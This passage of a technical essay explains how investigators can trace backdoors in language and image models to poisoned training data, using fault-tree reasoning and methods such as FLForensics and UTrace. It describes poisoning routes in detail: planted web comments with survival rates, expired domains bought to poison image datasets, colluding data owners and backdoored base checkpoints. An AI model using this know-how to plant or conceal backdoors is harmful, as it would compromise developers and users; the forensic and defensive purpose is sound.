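- The common cause has probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.
- Each sample arrives separately with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, so both do with probability 0.000081.
- The probability that both are present, by either route, is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000081, or about 0.00108.

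The probability that both samples are present, 0.00108, is almost 11 times the figure for independent samples. If both are in the data, the probability that the common cause put them there is 0.001 / 0.00108, or about 93%, even though it accounts for only a tenth of each sample's chance of being present.

The gap grows quickly with the number of samples the backdoor needs:

| Samples needed | Probability if independent | Probability with β = 0.1 | Share due to the common cause |
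| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.00108 | 93% |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.00100 | 99.9% |
| 12 | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.00100 | almost 100% |

A set of 12 is therefore about as probable as a set of three, so the order of a cut set is no longer a good guide to its probability. Redundant hardware has the same problem. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider a system that fails only if all three of its components fail, each with probability 1 in 1,000. The system's probability of failure is 1 in a billion if the failures are independent, but 1 in 100,000 if 1% of them have a common cause. They recommend including a common cause wherever a system relies on identical active components, such as pumps, and poisoned samples made to one recipe are at least as alike as two pumps of the same model.

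### Why failure rates don't describe an attacker

The beta-factor model still treats the common cause as an accident with a stable rate, which engineers can estimate from records of past failures. An investigator is unlikely to have such records for poisoned data. Even if they existed, they might not help, because an attacker chooses the combination of samples and can change it in response to a defence. A backdoor that needs 12 samples instead of three is much less likely to arise by accident, but an attacker can plant the additional samples.

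In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) study an attack that does depend partly on chance. The attacker posts comments on other people's websites and hopes that they end up in a language model's training data. To estimate the probability of this, the researchers first looked for comments on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found them on 3.4% of the pages. They then replaced comments in saved copies of these pages with poison. Of the replacements, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that remove low-quality pages. Multiplying the three rates gives a probability of about 0.13%.

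An attacker would have to try about 192,000 pages for a roughly even chance of getting 250 poisoned documents into the data, the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack. Only about 6,500 of those pages would have comments. If each page's inclusion is independent of the others', trying 220,000 pages raises the chance to about 98%. The attacker can therefore make enough attempts that reaching 250 is almost certain, even though each sample is independently unlikely to be included.

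The estimate may be too high because it counts every page with comments as open to the attacker. Some AI developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed the gibberish attack, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived.

### Treating each source as one event

If the samples arrived together, the investigator can treat their source as the basic event. Let P₁, P₂ and so on be the suspects from each source. For a set T of sources, define

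F(T) = f(all the suspects from the sources in T)

F is coherent whenever f is, because adding a source only adds samples. If one contributor supplied all the poison, hundreds of samples become one event, and that contributor alone forms both a minimal sufficient set of order 1 and a removal set.

Changing the basic event also removes much of the redundancy among samples. Suppose again that an attacker plants 500 samples and any 250 are enough, but the samples come from five accounts with 100 each. Three accounts provide 300 samples, which is enough, while two provide only 200. This is a 3/5 voting gate with ten minimal sufficient sets, compared with about 10¹⁴⁹ when each sample was an event. Removing any three accounts prevents the backdoor. If the investigator can show that one person ran all five accounts, the accounts become a single event too.

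Searching by source also takes less training. Deletion tests each source once, so it needs five tests instead of 500. Each test removes 100 samples, and the effect is easier to distinguish from variation between random seeds than the effect of removing one.

Engineers face a similar choice when they build fault trees, and Stamatelatos and colleagues say that analysts more often include too much detail than too little. Their example is a valve, which has more than a hundred parts. If the results list the parts separately, it is hard to see that they all belong to one valve. Similarly, a list of 250 poisoned samples can make it hard to see that they came from one contributor.

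Sources can also be too broad. If "everything from the web" is one source, it will almost certainly be a sufficient set of order 1, but that result is useless. The investigator should define the sources from records before running any tests, and make them as narrow as the records allow. Even when sources are well defined, testing them whole doesn't show how few of a source's samples were enough. Finding that number requires a search within the source.

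### Expired domains and copied text

Many large image datasets are lists of captions and web addresses, so users have to download the images themselves. By then, some of the domains may have expired, and an attacker can buy them and put different images at the old addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) calculates that $60 would have bought enough domains to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two such datasets. Carlini, in *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, reports that he bought expired domains and gained control of 0.01% of each of several popular datasets.

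In a dataset of 400 million images, 0.01% is 40,000 images. They would be 40,000 basic events if counted individually, far fewer if grouped by domain, and one if grouped by buyer. Registration records may help an investigator connect the domains, particularly if the domains all changed owners after the dataset's authors compiled the list.

The dataset's authors can protect its users by publishing a hash of each image, a short code calculated from the file. If a downloaded image doesn't match its hash, it has changed since the authors saw it. The mismatches would also give an investigator a good list of suspects, although an image can change for harmless reasons such as resizing. The investigator needs the copy of the data that the model was trained on, because a fresh download might contain none of the poison. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that the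 new owner of a domain can change its content at any time.

Grouping samples by domain works badly for poisoned comments. The 250 that reach the training data could be on 250 unrelated websites, so each site would look like a separate source with one odd page. The comments' common source is the person or program that posted them, but a web archive records each page's address and not necessarily each comment's author. Similar wording may be the only remaining way to link the comments.

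Poisoned samples can have a common cause even without a single attacker. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to spoil the data that models learn from. If many of them posted the same text, accurate records would show many unrelated people, and the common cause would be the text they copied.

These are demonstrations and declared intentions. A limited search for incidents from 2025 and 2026 found no confirmed case in which someone traced a deployed model's backdoor to planted training samples. Some cases may have gone unreported, since companies have little reason to publicise them.

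### Tracing poison to clients and data owners

Some methods trace poison directly to whoever supplied it. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents one called FLForensics. In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, the clients train it on their own data and return the changes to its weights, and the server combines these changes. The server never sees the training samples, so it can trace an attack no further than the client. A malicious client can also calculate a harmful update directly, in which case there may be no set of samples that explains it.

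FLForensics starts from one input on which the attack worked:

1. During training, the server saves the model and the clients' updates every ten rounds.
2. After the attack, it gives each client a score for how far their updates pushed the model towards the attacker's label on that input.
3. It calculates a second score in the same way for a random input with the same label.
4. It groups clients with similar pairs of scores and accuses the groups whose first score is high and whose second is comparatively low.

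The first score for client i is

sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾

where x is the attack input, y is the attacker's label, wₜ is the model in round t, αₜ is the learning rate and gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the client's update. This is close to TracIn, with a client's update in place of a training sample's gradient. A positive score means that the client's updates lowered the loss on the attacker's label.

The second score protects innocent clients. If the attacker's label is "bird", an innocent client with many bird pictures makes the model more likely to predict "bird" for any input, so they get a high first score. They also get a high second score, whereas a malicious client mostly affects inputs with the trigger. In one test on CIFAR-10, using the first score alone flagged 10 of the 80 innocent clients. Using both scores flagged none of them and still caught all 20 malicious clients.

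Jia and colleagues tested three attacks on five datasets, mostly with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The method classified at least 95% of the clients correctly in every case and never flagged more than 3.8% of the benign ones. In one of the CIFAR-10 tests, it missed a tenth of the malicious clients. Retraining without the flagged clients still cut the attack success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%, so the flagged clients were a removal set with t at 10%.

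The method is less reliable when the attack is weak. With a trigger of two by two pixels, the attack success rate was 0.1%, and the method found none of the malicious clients and wrongly flagged 12.5% of the innocent ones. An investigator should therefore confirm that an attack occurred before using the method to accuse anyone. Jia and colleagues suggest a check that compares the two scores. The check correctly recognised 96% of attack inputs and 98% of ordinary mistakes.

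Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, address a similar problem for data owners, such as hospitals, that train a model together using cryptography to keep their data secret from one another. UTrace compares the gradient of each training sample with that of the misclassified input. It uses only the direction of the gradients, so samples that the model has already learned well don't look unimportant. Each owner's score is the average over their k most similar samples:

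score of owner i = (1/k) × (sum of the k highest similarities in owner i's data)

If only 0.1% of an owner's data is poisoned, an average over all of it would hide the poison. If k, the number of samples averaged, is too small, the average can miss the poisoned samples, and if k is too large, it dilutes them. For images, k = 32 worked well against several attacks.

Rose and colleagues tested UTrace with ten data owners, dividing the poison among one to four of them. They set the threshold for an accusation so that very few innocent owners would exceed it. The table shows the share of malicious owners that UTrace identified on CIFAR-10:

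| Attack | One malicious owner | Four malicious owners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets (visible trigger, wrong labels) | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Subpopulation (wrong labels, no trigger) | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Witches' Brew (subtle changes, correct labels, no trigger) | 50.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent (backdoor with correct labels) | 35.3% | 0.2% |

UTrace works well for obvious triggers and poorly for subtle poison, especially when the poison is split among several owners. One likely reason is that each owner then holds fewer poisoned samples. The ranking of owners can still be useful when no score exceeds the threshold. In the Witches' Brew tests, the owner with the highest score was always malicious, even when four owners were malicious and UTrace flagged none of them.

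### Missing records, shared guilt and collusion

Tracing poisoned samples to a source depends on records that may be missing or false. An attacker can open many accounts or copy someone else's style to frame them. UTrace also relies on honest reports of misclassified inputs, because a false report could be designed to incriminate a data owner. Even an accurate result may point to a victim, since the malicious clients that Jia and colleagues consider can be ordinary participants whose devices an attacker has taken over. It is therefore safer to conclude that the poison came through an account than that the account's owner put it there.

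A source of poisoned samples can also contain clean ones. Deleting every page with a poisoned comment would delete the articles above the comments too, and excluding a hospital would remove the records of all its genuine patients. If clean data is scarce, the investigator may prefer to identify the source first and then look for the poisoned samples within it.

Collusion brings back the problem of redundancy at the level of sources. If two owners each supply enough poison to create the backdoor, removing either one leaves it in place, so testing owners one at a time would clear both. Rose and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised model. Let Θc be the set of models that fit the clean data as well as possible, and Θp the set that fit the poisoned data as well as possible. If at least one model belongs to both sets, then for any mixture of the two kinds of data,

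best models for the mixture = Θc ∩ Θp

The loss on the mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its two parts. If a model minimises both losses, it also minimises the average, and any other model that minimises the average must minimise both losses too. This holds for any proportions, so removing one of several poisoned owners doesn't change which models minimise the average as long as some poison remains. A backdoored model can easily minimise both losses, because clean inputs don't contain the trigger and a large enough model can learn both behaviours.

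In this idealised case, the malicious owners are inputs to an OR gate. Each is a minimal sufficient set, and the only minimal removal set contains all of them. Real training differs from this ideal, since experiments show that too little poison has no effect. Still, the result explains why more accurate unlearning wouldn't help someone who removes one owner at a time. UTrace avoids the problem because it scores each sample on a fixed set of saved models, so the score doesn't depend on whether other owners hold copies. But it assumes that fewer than half the owners are malicious.

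With only a few owners, retraining can also reveal collusion. Deletion finds a minimal removal set among ten owners in ten tests. The investigator starts by excluding all ten, then readmits them one at a time, retraining the model each time and keeping the owner in if the backdoor does not return. If two owners were each enough to cause the backdoor, only those two would still be excluded at the end.

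### Causes outside the training data

Companies often fine-tune a model that someone else trained, and that base model may already have a backdoor. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses both poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints as ways to make coding agents run an attacker's code. *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (TechNews, 2026) reports that the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and modify, for less than $100.

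If the base model is backdoored and fine-tuning doesn't remove the backdoor, then f(∅) = 1. The empty set is sufficient, so it is the only minimal sufficient set, and there is no removal set. No subset of the fine-tuning data is to blame, but an investigator who didn't check f(∅) could still produce a list of suspicious samples, because an attribution method always ranks some sample first.

A result of f(∅) = 1 could also mean that the investigator left some poison in the supposedly clean data. To tell these explanations apart, the investigator can replace the base model and the fine-tuning data separately with versions they trust. In the table, event B is using the suspect base model and event D is using the suspect data. The two together are known to produce the backdoor.

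| Suspect base, trusted data | Trusted base, suspect data | Minimal cut sets | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoor | No backdoor | {B} | The base model is enough |
| No backdoor | Backdoor | {D} | The data is enough |
| Backdoor | Backdoor | {B}, {D} | Either is enough |
| No backdoor | No backdoor | {B, D} | Both are needed |

The last case could arise if the base model had learned the trigger too weakly to reach t and the fine-tuning data strengthened it. A search through the fine-tuning data would then find a minimal sufficient set smaller than the one needed to backdoor a clean model. A report that named only those samples would omit the base model's contribution to the backdoor.

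The trusted base should be as similar as possible to the suspect one, because models of different sizes can respond differently to the same poison. Testing the suspect base model for the trigger before fine-tuning isn't enough, because clean fine-tuning can make a weak backdoor much stronger, as it did in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*.
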